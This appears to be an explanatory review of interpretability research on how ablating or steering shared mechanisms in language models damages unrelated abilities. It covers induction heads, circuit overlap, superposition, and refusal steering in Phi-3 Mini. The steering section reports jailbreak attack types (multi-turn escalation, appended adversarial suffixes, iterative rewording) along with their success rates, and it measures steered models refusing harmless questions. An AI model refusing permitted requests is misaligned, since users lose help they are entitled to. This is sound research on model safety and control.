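# Collateral damage from changing shared mechanisms in language models

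## What is a shared mechanism, and why does changing it affect other tasks?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its abilities develop during training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The model uses any internal mechanism that forms during training on every kind of text where it helps. A part whose output several different tasks need is called a shared mechanism. If a developer switches off a shared mechanism to remove one bad habit, tasks that the developer didn't want to change may also get worse. This harm is called collateral damage.

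Copying is one of the simplest examples. If a text has already contained "Mrs Dalloway" and the latest word is "Mrs", "Dalloway" is a good guess for the next word. Small parts of the model called induction heads produce this guess. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that, after a sequence A B … A, make B more likely to come next. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found only 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights.

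Quoting a sentence requires this kind of copying, and so does completing a program, because programs reuse names. The code model in *Structural Language Models of Code* (2019) had a hand-built copying mechanism and did 7.3 to 9.1% worse without it. A model stuck repeating the same sentence until it reaches its length limit is also copying.

The obvious way to fix the loop is to switch off the copying. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They silenced the 31 heads (3% of the total) with the strongest induction pattern, and looping fell sharply. They also gave the model ten labeled sequences, some with a pattern such as "X H X H" and some without, and asked it to label a new one. With those heads silenced, the share of patterned sequences it recognized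 fell by 53 to 77 percentage points across five such tasks.

Disabling heads that copy tokens also affects quotation and code. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled 32 of these heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a literary sentence word for word, but it paraphrased the sentence. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact equivalent. Together with the looping experiment, these results show that the same kind of head matters for all three tasks. They don't show that the same set of heads does all three, because these experiments used different models and selected heads differently from the looping experiment.

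Loops also have other causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arose after ordinary prose with loops that they triggered by putting a repeated passage in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, two attention heads favored the repeated token in both conditions, while other heads did so in only one. In the loops that arose after ordinary prose, many heads each contributed a little. The researchers measured what each head's output favored but did not switch heads off, so this is weaker evidence about causes. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a single mechanism causes all repetition.

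### The parts of the network

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. It starts as a representation of the token, and each component adds its output to it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) writes the vector that reaches any layer as an exact sum of the token's embedding, the position's embedding if the model has one, and the output of every earlier component.

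The two kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single position. Both "read" the stream by multiplying it by fixed weights and "write" to it by adding a vector. A component is upstream of another if it comes earlier in this computation and downstream if it comes later. The two need not be in adjacent layers to interact, because anything added in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 10 unless something cancels it. In the twelve-layer GPT-2 small, Wang found a median distance of five layers between attention heads with unusually strong connections.

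Researchers call the set of parts causally responsible for a task its circuit. These can be whole components, single neurons inside an MLP block, or features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) that represents a concept, such as French text or a negative tone. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

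There are four main ways to interfere with all this:

- Ablation replaces a component's output, or the part of an activation along some direction, with zero or an average value.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or fixes a feature's value, while the model runs.
- Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses some chosen knowledge, the forget set, and keeps the rest, the retain set.
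- Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer for a chosen fact.

### What a push does to another task

Call the activation at some layer h, and let v be a direction of length 1. Steering with strength α gives

h′ = h + αv

and ablating the direction gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where the dot product v·h measures how much of v the activation contains. In practice v often comes from a simple average. Contrastive activation addition, the method that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied, subtracts the activations on examples without a behavior from those on examples with it, and takes the mean difference.

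Now suppose some unrelated task depends on a downstream part that reads along another direction of length 1, w. Before the intervention its reading is w·h. Substituting h′ gives the new reading:

- after steering, w·h + α(w·v)
- after ablation, w·h − (v·h)(w·v)

Since both vectors have length 1, w·v is the cosine of the angle between them. With α = 8 and a cosine of 0.1, steering changes the other task's reading by 0.8 on every input, whether or not the unwanted behavior was about to occur. The effect of ablation depends on the input. If the activation contained 5 units of v, ablation changes the other task's reading by −0.5, and if it contained none, the reading stays the same. Both methods leave the other task's reading unchanged on every input only if the cosine is exactly zero, which is the condition Braun (2026) gives in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*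 for changing two features independently.

Whether 0.8 is large depends on the size of the residual stream and how close the downstream part is to a tipping point. Raj therefore reports strength as a ratio, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. If the typical length is 40, an added vector of length 8 has a relative strength of 0.2, which is the strength Raj used when measuring how steering one behavior affects others.

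A cosine of 0.1 is well above what chance would produce. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosine between random directions averages 1/d, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical cosine is about 1/64 and the same push moves the other reading by only about 0.125. Trained weights are not random, however. Wang compared the directions that neurons in GPT-2 small write with the directions that later neurons read, some 620 million pairs, and found 140,927 with a cosine of 0.2 or more in size, where about 14 would be expected by chance. That is still a tiny fraction of all pairs, so a given push will strongly affect a few later neurons and barely affect most of the others.

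The algebra covers only the first step, in which the downstream part reads the stream. That part then applies a nonlinear function, and later layers can amplify or cancel the change. Raj's results suggest that these later steps matter a great deal. Over 1,176 measurements in four models, the cosine between two behaviors' steering directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one on the other. The correlation was 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes. Cosines between concept vectors therefore predict collateral damage poorly. The results are still consistent with the algebra, because the steering direction for a behavior need not be the direction along which the model reads it.

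### A toy network

A small hypothetical network shows why the place to intervene should be chosen carefully. In this network, three detectors feed a mechanism M that copies earlier text. Detector A outputs 1 when the text has begun to loop, B when the user has asked for a quotation, and C when a program needs a name it has used before. Each outputs 0 otherwise. M copies whenever at least one detector outputs 1.

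| Intervention | Loop | Quotation | Code name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | copies | copies | copies |
| Set M to zero | stops | stops | stops |
| Subtract 1 from M's input | stops | stops | stops |
| Set A to zero | stops | copies | copies |

Zeroing M removes the loop, but it also removes two wanted behaviors. Steering M's input has the same problem. When only one detector is on, the sum is 1 regardless of which condition held, so subtracting 1 brings it to 0 in every case. Zeroing A removes only the loop.

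This is too neat, and it is worth being explicit about what it takes for granted.

It assumes that the detectors are separate. Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads are upstream detectors, which recognize a pattern and then activate "repetition neurons" that enforce the repeated output. If that is right, the heads are both upstream and heavily shared, so acting upstream does not guarantee precision. Something closer to A may exist among the neurons in the middle layers. When the team silenced 250 repetition neurons in the middle fifth of Llama-3.1-8B, looping fell and recognition of patterned sequences dropped by only 1.5 to 7 points. Silencing 250 in the last fifth cut looping by up to 40% but lowered recognition by 38 to 68 points.

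It also leaves out the backup routes that real models have. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads in their models, the models could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but Llama-2-7b could still copy lists of English words through a second set of heads that carries the meaning of whole words. Wang also found redundancy among heads. Freezing the five recognized induction heads of GPT-2 small destroyed 60.8% of its copying ability, while freezing a group of 30 heads that included those five destroyed 94.7%, although the extra heads did almost nothing individually. A backup route can reduce the damage to wanted tasks, but it can also preserve the unwanted behavior.

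Finally, the toy example assumes that A drives the behavior. A signal may reliably rise when a loop begins but play no part in causing it. Zeroing such a signal would not stop the loop or harm other tasks.

### Three sources of damage

Suppose an intervention works, but a score on an unrelated test drops. One explanation, as in the toy network, is that both tasks depended on M. There are at least two other explanations, and they require different remedies.

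Two tasks truly share a mechanism when they need the same computation. Choosing a better direction inside the mechanism won't help then, because there is no separate piece to remove. The remaining options are to intervene somewhere else or only some of the time. It is easy to mistake overlap for sharing, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) finds heavy overlap between the circuits of unrelated tasks and gives two possible reasons. MLP blocks may do general jobs, such as storing knowledge, that everything downstream depends on. Or the tasks may use different features that happen to sit in the same block, in which case they share a location but not a function.

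That second possibility comes from superposition, in which an activation represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, if three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, and adding 8 along one changes the readings of the other two by −4. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, but there are many more of them. A network can still work despite this overlap because few features are active at once and its nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of interference. Steering weakens that protection by holding one feature on at every token where it is applied, often at high strength.

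*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that steering can damage behavior it should preserve even after researchers have located the right concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can also pick up other factors that occur alongside the target. For example, if the honest answers in a dataset are also longer, the "honesty" vector will partly represent length.

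Concepts can also overlap because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference, which comes from packing many concepts into limited space. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can be useful because the presence of one is evidence for the other. Braun gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment. Toxic text is usually negative, and a model that separated the two completely would lose that information. In such cases superposition is hard to distinguish from sharing, and it is not obvious that any intervention could change one concept without affecting the other.

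The remaining source of damage is activations unlike any the model met in training. An intervention can produce these whether or not it changes the directions another task uses, and later layers never learned to process them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius r, and an intervention combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another. If both points are on the edge of the disc, the new point can be r√2 from the center, which is outside the disc. The paper also reports measurable shifts away from the natural distribution of activations with three common research methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoder.

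Such a shift can be harmless, for example when the later weights multiply the change by zero, so nothing downstream differs. Grant and colleagues call a shift "pernicious" if it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, or changes the model's behavior in ways the experiment doesn't reveal. Steering in a straight line seems especially likely to push activations outside their normal range when a concept's activations lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that following the curve changed the answers more smoothly and naturally than cutting across it. Setting a component to zero carries a similar risk because it may never normally take that value, which is one reason many experimenters substitute an average instead.

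Telling these sources of damage apart requires controls. Varying the steering strength is not enough because, as Braun notes, stronger steering worsens both entanglement between features and departures from the normal range. One control is to steer with a random direction of the same length. If it does as much harm, the meaning of the chosen direction can't be the cause. Another is to correct the chosen direction, which should reduce damage from accidental overlap but not damage from true sharing. Damage from true sharing should also fall mainly on tasks that plausibly need the shared function.

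One of Wang's experiments shows that even with a control, it can be hard to separate the causes of damage. Wang chose two directions that many heads read or write and that carry mostly information about position, and removed them from the stream at every layer, using the ablation formula extended to two directions. Across six models this destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying ability, whereas removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%, so generic disruption doesn't explain the lost copying. But the loss on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, also rose by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. A rise of 1.6 nats, the figure for GPT-2 small, cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fifth on average. A rise of 9.7 nats divides it by roughly 16,000, far more than lost copying could plausibly explain. The rest might come from other functions that need the same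 position signal, from unrelated features lying partly along those two directions, or from later layers receiving activations they had never seen, and a random control can't show how much each contributes.

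## How much machinery do different tasks share?

One way to measure how much machinery tasks share is to locate each task's circuit, ablate one of the circuits, and test how well the model still does the other tasks. If the circuit for addition is specific to addition, the model should still answer science questions without it. Li and Subramani ran this test on six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B.

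The models had to add two-digit numbers, evaluate logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", pick the color of an object from a passage, and answer science exam questions from an easy set (ARC Easy) and a hard one (ARC Challenge). Circuit researchers often use the sixth task, indirect object identification (IOI). For example, a text mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew".

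### The specificity gap

To find a circuit, Li and Subramani pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. For IOI, they swap the names. Every unit in the model then gets a score:

score = (activation on the corrupted prompt − activation on the original) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates how much that log-probability would change if this unit carried the wrong information. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important unit. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a similar product but computes the gradient with different rules.

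Li and Subramani defined the circuit for one example as the top 10% of units by score, and the circuit for a task as the units that appear in at least half of its example circuits. They did this once with whole components as the units and once with single MLP neurons. They then set each circuit's activations to zero and, as a control, zeroed random sets of units matched for size and type.

The specificity gap compares a task's loss from its own circuit with its loss from the others:

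gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − mean accuracy lost when ablating the other five circuits

Suppose removing a model's addition circuit lowers its addition score by 80 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 79 points on average. With a gap of only 1 point, the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition.

| Circuit units and scoring method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
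|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The necessity column shows how much more damage zero-ablating a circuit does than zero-ablating a random set. Component circuits found with EAP-IG score high, but removing one task's circuit hurts the other tasks almost as much as its own. Neuron circuits score about as high, and removing one hurts its own task far more than the others.

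The RelP result for components is harder to interpret. Necessity is only 0.11, so the gap may be small just because these circuits did little to begin with. The average gap also combines different results, about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. The claim that component circuits are important but unspecific is therefore supported mostly by the EAP-IG results.

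Even there, the number of components removed matters. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of those blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, so heavy overlap is partly a result of circuit size. A model without 20 of its 26 MLP blocks is also unlikely to do anything well. The circuits in Llama-3.2-3B contain more heads, but they still include between 16 and all 28 of its MLP blocks.

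Removing fewer components is a fairer test. Removing the top 5% leaves the gap near zero, apart from a few cases in the Gemma models. When only the top 1% are removed, which is three components in Gemma 2 2B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition becomes specific to that task in most models. The result is therefore good evidence that tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, but weaker evidence that a developer could never find a component that serves only one task.

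### Precise circuits vary from example to example

The neurons that matter for a task change from one example to the next, which weakens the case for targeting neurons instead of components. Li and Subramani define reuse as the number of units (components or neurons) that recur in at least half of a task's examples, divided by the number in one example's circuit. Under EAP-IG, median reuse is 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, one example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but on average only 2,242 recur in at least half of the examples.

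A fixed list of neurons can therefore miss most of what the model does on a given input. IOI is the extreme case, where ablating the neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. The recurring features probably encode the sentence template, and the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

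The neuron circuits can still be useful despite low reuse, because changing the small recurring set still did serious damage for most of the other tasks. A developer who moves from components to neurons loses coverage, and how much depends on the task. Reuse for addition in Gemma 2 2B was 4% with neurons and 41% with features, while reuse with features was at most 5% for the logic task and both science tasks.

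### What the shared parts are

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into a core shared by both tasks and the parts exclusive to each. Ablating the core caused the largest drop in performance on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive parts generally damaged other tasks at least as much as their own, so the parts of a circuit that remain after removing the shared ones are not cleanly task-specific.

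For addition, by contrast, ablating the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. This may be partly because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, including several that the other circuits lack.

In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Given how many MLP blocks each circuit has, chance alone would put only about three in all six. The heads appear to have general jobs:

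- Head 10 in layer 4 is an attention sink. It places 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no content, and under 10% on the body of the prompt.
- Head 18 in layer 15 places 74% of its attention on the body, and there it favors whatever the task is about: digits in addition, logical values in the logic task, names in IOI.
- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the two, and in multiple-choice questions it looks at the answer labels more than most heads do.

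This comes from 16 prompts per task and describes where the heads attend, which is only indirect evidence of what they compute. Nobody has yet done the same for the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the core.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found the same backbone in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They traced circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion weights, and every circuit contained every MLP block. But the circuits for two different tasks typically shared few edges, the individual connections between components. For the median pair of tasks, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either was 0.11, or 0.10 excluding the MLP backbone.

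### Common algorithm or common parts?

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) drew a more hopeful conclusion from overlap. It compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads the colors of three objects and must name the color of one. In GPT2-Medium, 32 heads mattered for at least one of the tasks, and 25 of them (78%) mattered for both.

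The steps are also similar. Early heads detect a repeated word, middle heads pass on what the repetition implies, and late "mover heads" copy a word from the text to the output. The main difference is in the middle, where IOI uses "inhibition heads" to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while Colored Objects uses a different group to steer them toward the object in question.

Li and Subramani object that this kind of overlap cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. In their own data, the component circuits for addition and science questions overlap heavily, yet it is hard to think of an interesting algorithm that the two have in common. They are right that the 78% overlap reported by Merullo and colleagues does not by itself establish a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues also traced only attention heads for the two tasks behind that figure,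 so it leaves out the MLP blocks that dominate the shared core in the newer study.

Merullo and colleagues have much stronger evidence of a common algorithm than the overlap percentage, because they tested a prediction about what the shared heads do. GPT2-Medium named the right color only 49.6% of the time, seemingly because the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colors alike. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one late head with a related role to attend to the wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the IOI circuit. The intervention isn't a practical fix, since it requires knowing the answer in advance.

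For two less similar tasks, choosing a plausible end year for a war and naming a country's capital, only 17 to 25% of the circuit components also appeared in the circuits for IOI or Colored Objects. These figures include MLP blocks, so they are not strictly comparable with the 78% figure, but they suggest that the heads shared by IOI and Colored Objects are not simply parts that every task needs.

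Two tasks can also use the same algorithm while sharing few important heads. In a preliminary look at larger models, Merullo and colleagues found that the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet four of the important IOI heads in GPT2-XL acted as mover heads on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so it may run the same algorithm with different heads for each task.

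One part of a model can also do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73% of the attention heads it linked to a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, but that a head serving several tasks often produced a different output in each.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B three facts about which points in a small graph are connected, then asked about either Fact 1 or Fact 2. Adding a vector early in the network made the models answer about the other fact, although the written question stayed the same. This happened on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. Two attention heads later in the network that had responded mostly to Fact 1 now responded mostly to Fact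 2. In Gemma, Fact 2's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other.

These heads seem to read out whichever fact the earlier layers have marked as relevant, which is one function if described generally and two if described by content. Mover heads are similar, since they copy whatever they attend to. For such parts, the choice between "common algorithm" and "common infrastructure" is a bit artificial. Ablating them harms every task that needs the readout, and the tasks differ in the signals that reach these parts.

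### How much depends on the method?

The main result changes little with the type of ablation. Zeroing can push activations outside their normal range, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation, using averages over corrupted prompts. The accuracy losses for component circuits correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation, and the specificity gaps rose only slightly.

They did not try patching, which gives each unit the value it has on the matching corrupted prompt. This omission matters because patching should make components look more specialized than zeroing does. A patched block that does general work, such as representing word meanings, keeps doing it on a nearly identical text, and the model loses only the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

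Hanna and colleagues found some sign of this when they kept one task's circuit intact, patched everything outside it and measured how well the model did another task. Even with circuits made of whole components, those for grammar and word-meaning tasks did better on one another's tasks than on reasoning or recall. Their experiment tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, while the specificity gap tests whether it is necessary, so both findings can be true.

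The scoring method matters more, because EAP-IG and RelP often pick different components for the same task. Even in the Llama models, where their scores agree best, the overlap between the two methods' circuits is 0.15 to 0.45. Neurons are far more task-specific than components under both methods, so that result is fairly reliable. The exact set of components in a circuit is less reliable, and a developer who plans to intervene on a behavior's circuit should check whether another method finds the same components.

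The measured overlap also depends on the cutoff for which heads count. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found about 20% overlap between the heads for grammar and for arithmetic when it included weak heads, while the most critical heads for two related numerical tasks were largely different. Simple counts can also understate how much tasks share. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found mostly separate edges for arithmetic and language in five models. But some circuits with few edges in common could still partly perform each other's tasks, perhaps because a few high-impact edges serve several tasks.

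The neuron result has the best independent support. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, whereas Li and Subramani's largest model had 4 billion. They sorted the tasks into language, formal, physical and social reasoning, and took only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Patching one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

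So neurons can be quite selective between broad domains, but changing them does a lot of damage to closely related tasks. If the unwanted behavior and the ability worth keeping both involve grammar, for example, the 25.9% figure is more relevant.

### From whole components to directions

Few practical interventions switch off dozens of components. Li and Subramani think component reuse may still cause problems for model editing, because the weight matrix that holds a fact can contribute to many other behaviors. They say their results apply less directly to safety methods that alter directions.

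Zeroing an MLP block removes everything it writes to the residual stream, while ablating a direction removes one dimension out of thousands. Ablating a direction could therefore leave another task intact if the two tasks share only the block, but not if they need the same feature. Measuring component overlap can't distinguish these cases.

Directions can evidently be much more selective than the components that write them. The strongest evidence comes from the sparse-feature experiment, because each feature is a direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components.

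Ablating a task's own features reduced accuracy by 100% on addition and by 55 to 72% on the color task and the two science tasks. Although the average circuit had only 226 of some 426,000 features, ablating another task's features still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by an average of 26 to 31%. That average includes closely related tasks, such as the two science sets, so the harm to unrelated ones may be smaller.

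These numbers don't carry over directly to steering. The experiment removed hundreds of features across many layers, whereas a steering vector usually acts along one direction in one layer, which could make steering less disruptive. But steering changes the activations even when the feature is absent. The same change can also have different effects. In versions of their two models trained on graph tasks, Mohapatra and Bassett found that the same change to one head moved a later head 1.4 to 1.5 times as much, in mean squared terms, when the fact in question could affect the answer than when it could not. A steering vector that looks harmless on one task could therefore do more damage on another, even if it acts through the same heads.

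## How much ability does steering cost?

Steering reduces performance on other tasks by only a point or two in some experiments, but in others it leaves the model barely better than guessing.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, reported an early clear case of steering reducing a model's ability. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had safety training, to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer, then found that fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one plainly unsafe request. They amplified candidates from this group on 250 prompts, kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently, and fixed its value at 10 or 12 regardless of the text.

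The table shows refusal rates on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised requests. MMLU contains four-option exam questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

| Setting | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
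| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The increase in refusals of safe prompts is unsurprising, but the sharp drop in accuracy on exam and math questions is much stranger, since guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

The system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering, barely lowered either ability score. But it also raised refusal of unsafe prompts much less than steering did, so these rows aren't a like-for-like comparison. Crescendo, a test in which another model leads the conversation toward a harmful request over up to ten turns, allows a fairer one. The average attack success rate fell from 55.9% to 29.4% with the system prompt and to 32.6% with the feature at 12. Protection was roughly the same, but the MMLU score was 68.0% with the prompt and 36.0% with steering.

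The system prompt increased refusals of harmless questions even more than steering did. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words (such as how to kill a Python process), the model refused 55.2% of the safe questions with the system prompt, 45.6% with the feature set to 12, and 21.6% with neither.

### Entanglement, or too strong a push?

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model scored lower in every MMLU category, including math, and chose option C far more often than any other. They checked whether the model was refusing to answer questions, which would have explained the lower scores, but found no refusals. Steering seems to have disrupted how the model picks an answer more than it removed knowledge about sensitive subjects.

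Amplifying the refusal feature might reduce general ability because the two share machinery, or because amplifying any feature this hard does general harm. To test this, the team amplified a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature, and one answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is evidently not specific to refusal.

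The comparison with the philosophy feature is suggestive, but it isn't a clean control. The feature came from the same list of features active during a refusal, so it may be partly related to refusal. Fixing two features at the same value also doesn't guarantee that they disturb the model equally, because later layers may be more sensitive to one direction than the other. Random directions of the same length would have been a better comparison.

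The way the method fixes a feature makes general harm more likely. Let z be the feature's current value, d its direction in the autoencoder and c the chosen value. Since the team added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c − z)d

Fixing the refusal feature at 12 adds 4d on a request where the feature is already at 8, but 12d on an arithmetic problem, where it is presumably at zero. The method therefore makes the largest change on inputs where steering is least needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags the prompt as needing it, which would avoid this particular problem.

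The strength of steering clearly matters. With two refusal features fixed at only 4, MMLU scores fell by 3 points and GSM8K scores rose by 2. Even this weak setting cut the success rate of one kind of attack, which appends machine-generated text to suppress refusal, from 53.8% to 13.0%. But a value of 4 was not enough against every attack. When another model kept rewording the request, fixing the main feature at 4 lowered the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, and lowering it to 10% required a value of 12.

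The choice of feature matters too. The second refusal feature alone lowered MMLU to 57.5%, about as far as the main feature did at 10, but left GSM8K at 76.9%, compared with 70.0% for the main feature. A single amount of disruption can't account for both scores. The second feature also made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts, 79.1%. The team saw the same broad trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B, where a refusal feature raised refusal of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%.

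### Steering under a limit

Steering strength can be lowered to avoid losses as large as a halved math score. Raj set a limit on ability loss first and then looked for the largest steering effect within it. Raj tested 56 cases, steering seven behaviors both up and down in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviors were sycophancy (agreeing with the user), refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs.

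For each behavior, Raj computed a contrastive vector at every layer and chose the layer where it changed the behavior most. Raj measured this change by the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behavior when it had two answers to choose from. Raj tested ability only after choosing the layer, using MMLU, the harder ARC science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. From a handful of strengths, Raj took the one with the largest effect that kept the loss on each test within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit. If no useful strength passed, Raj set the strength to zero.

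Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions. A case passed if the effect on the behavior was still reliably above zero and all three abilities were still within the limit.

| Limit on ability loss | Cases with a nonzero strength | Survived the retest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

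The percentages exclude cases where the procedure applied no steering. Of all 56 cases, only 16% had a working intervention at the 1-point limit.

At that limit, the effect on behavior held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so the failures were almost always in ability. Across all 109 distinct interventions, the behavioral effects were stable on average, with a mean gain in probability of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones.

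But a failed retest doesn't prove that steering lowered the score by more than a point. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the pessimistic end of the interval is about 1.2 points below zero, so the case fails. The procedure also favors the most effective strength that passes, so many of the chosen strengths are close to the limit and can easily exceed it on a new sample of questions. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to this kind of noise. The results for the 3- and 5-point limits are more informative.

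These results might slightly understate what steering can do, because Raj chose each layer only for its effect on behavior. Another layer might have given a similar effect with less loss of ability.

#### Random vectors as a control

Raj also checked whether the direction of the vector mattered or whether any push would have changed the answers. Each of the 109 interventions faced three kinds of control, with 20 vectors of each kind:

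- random vectors of the same length
- vectors computed from the same examples, but with the labels "shows the behavior" and "doesn't" swapped at random
- random vectors scaled until they shifted the model's next-word predictions on 48 unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did

All three controls had average effects close to zero. The third is the strictest because it matches the general disturbance as well as the length of the push. Since the real vectors still moved the behavior far more, disruption alone doesn't explain their effect. The results were less clear in individual cases, where the real vector moved the behavior more than nearly all of its label-swapped controls 72.5% of the time.

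Raj used the random vectors to check the gain in behavior but did not put them through the ability tests. These controls therefore don't show whether a sycophancy vector lowers MMLU scores more than a random vector of the same length would, a question the philosophy feature also left open.

#### Abilities outside the limit

The limit protected three abilities. To measure the effect on others, Raj tested the interventions chosen at the 3-point limit on GSM8K and ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts it, rose by 6.6%, so the typical probability of the correct next token was about 6% lower.

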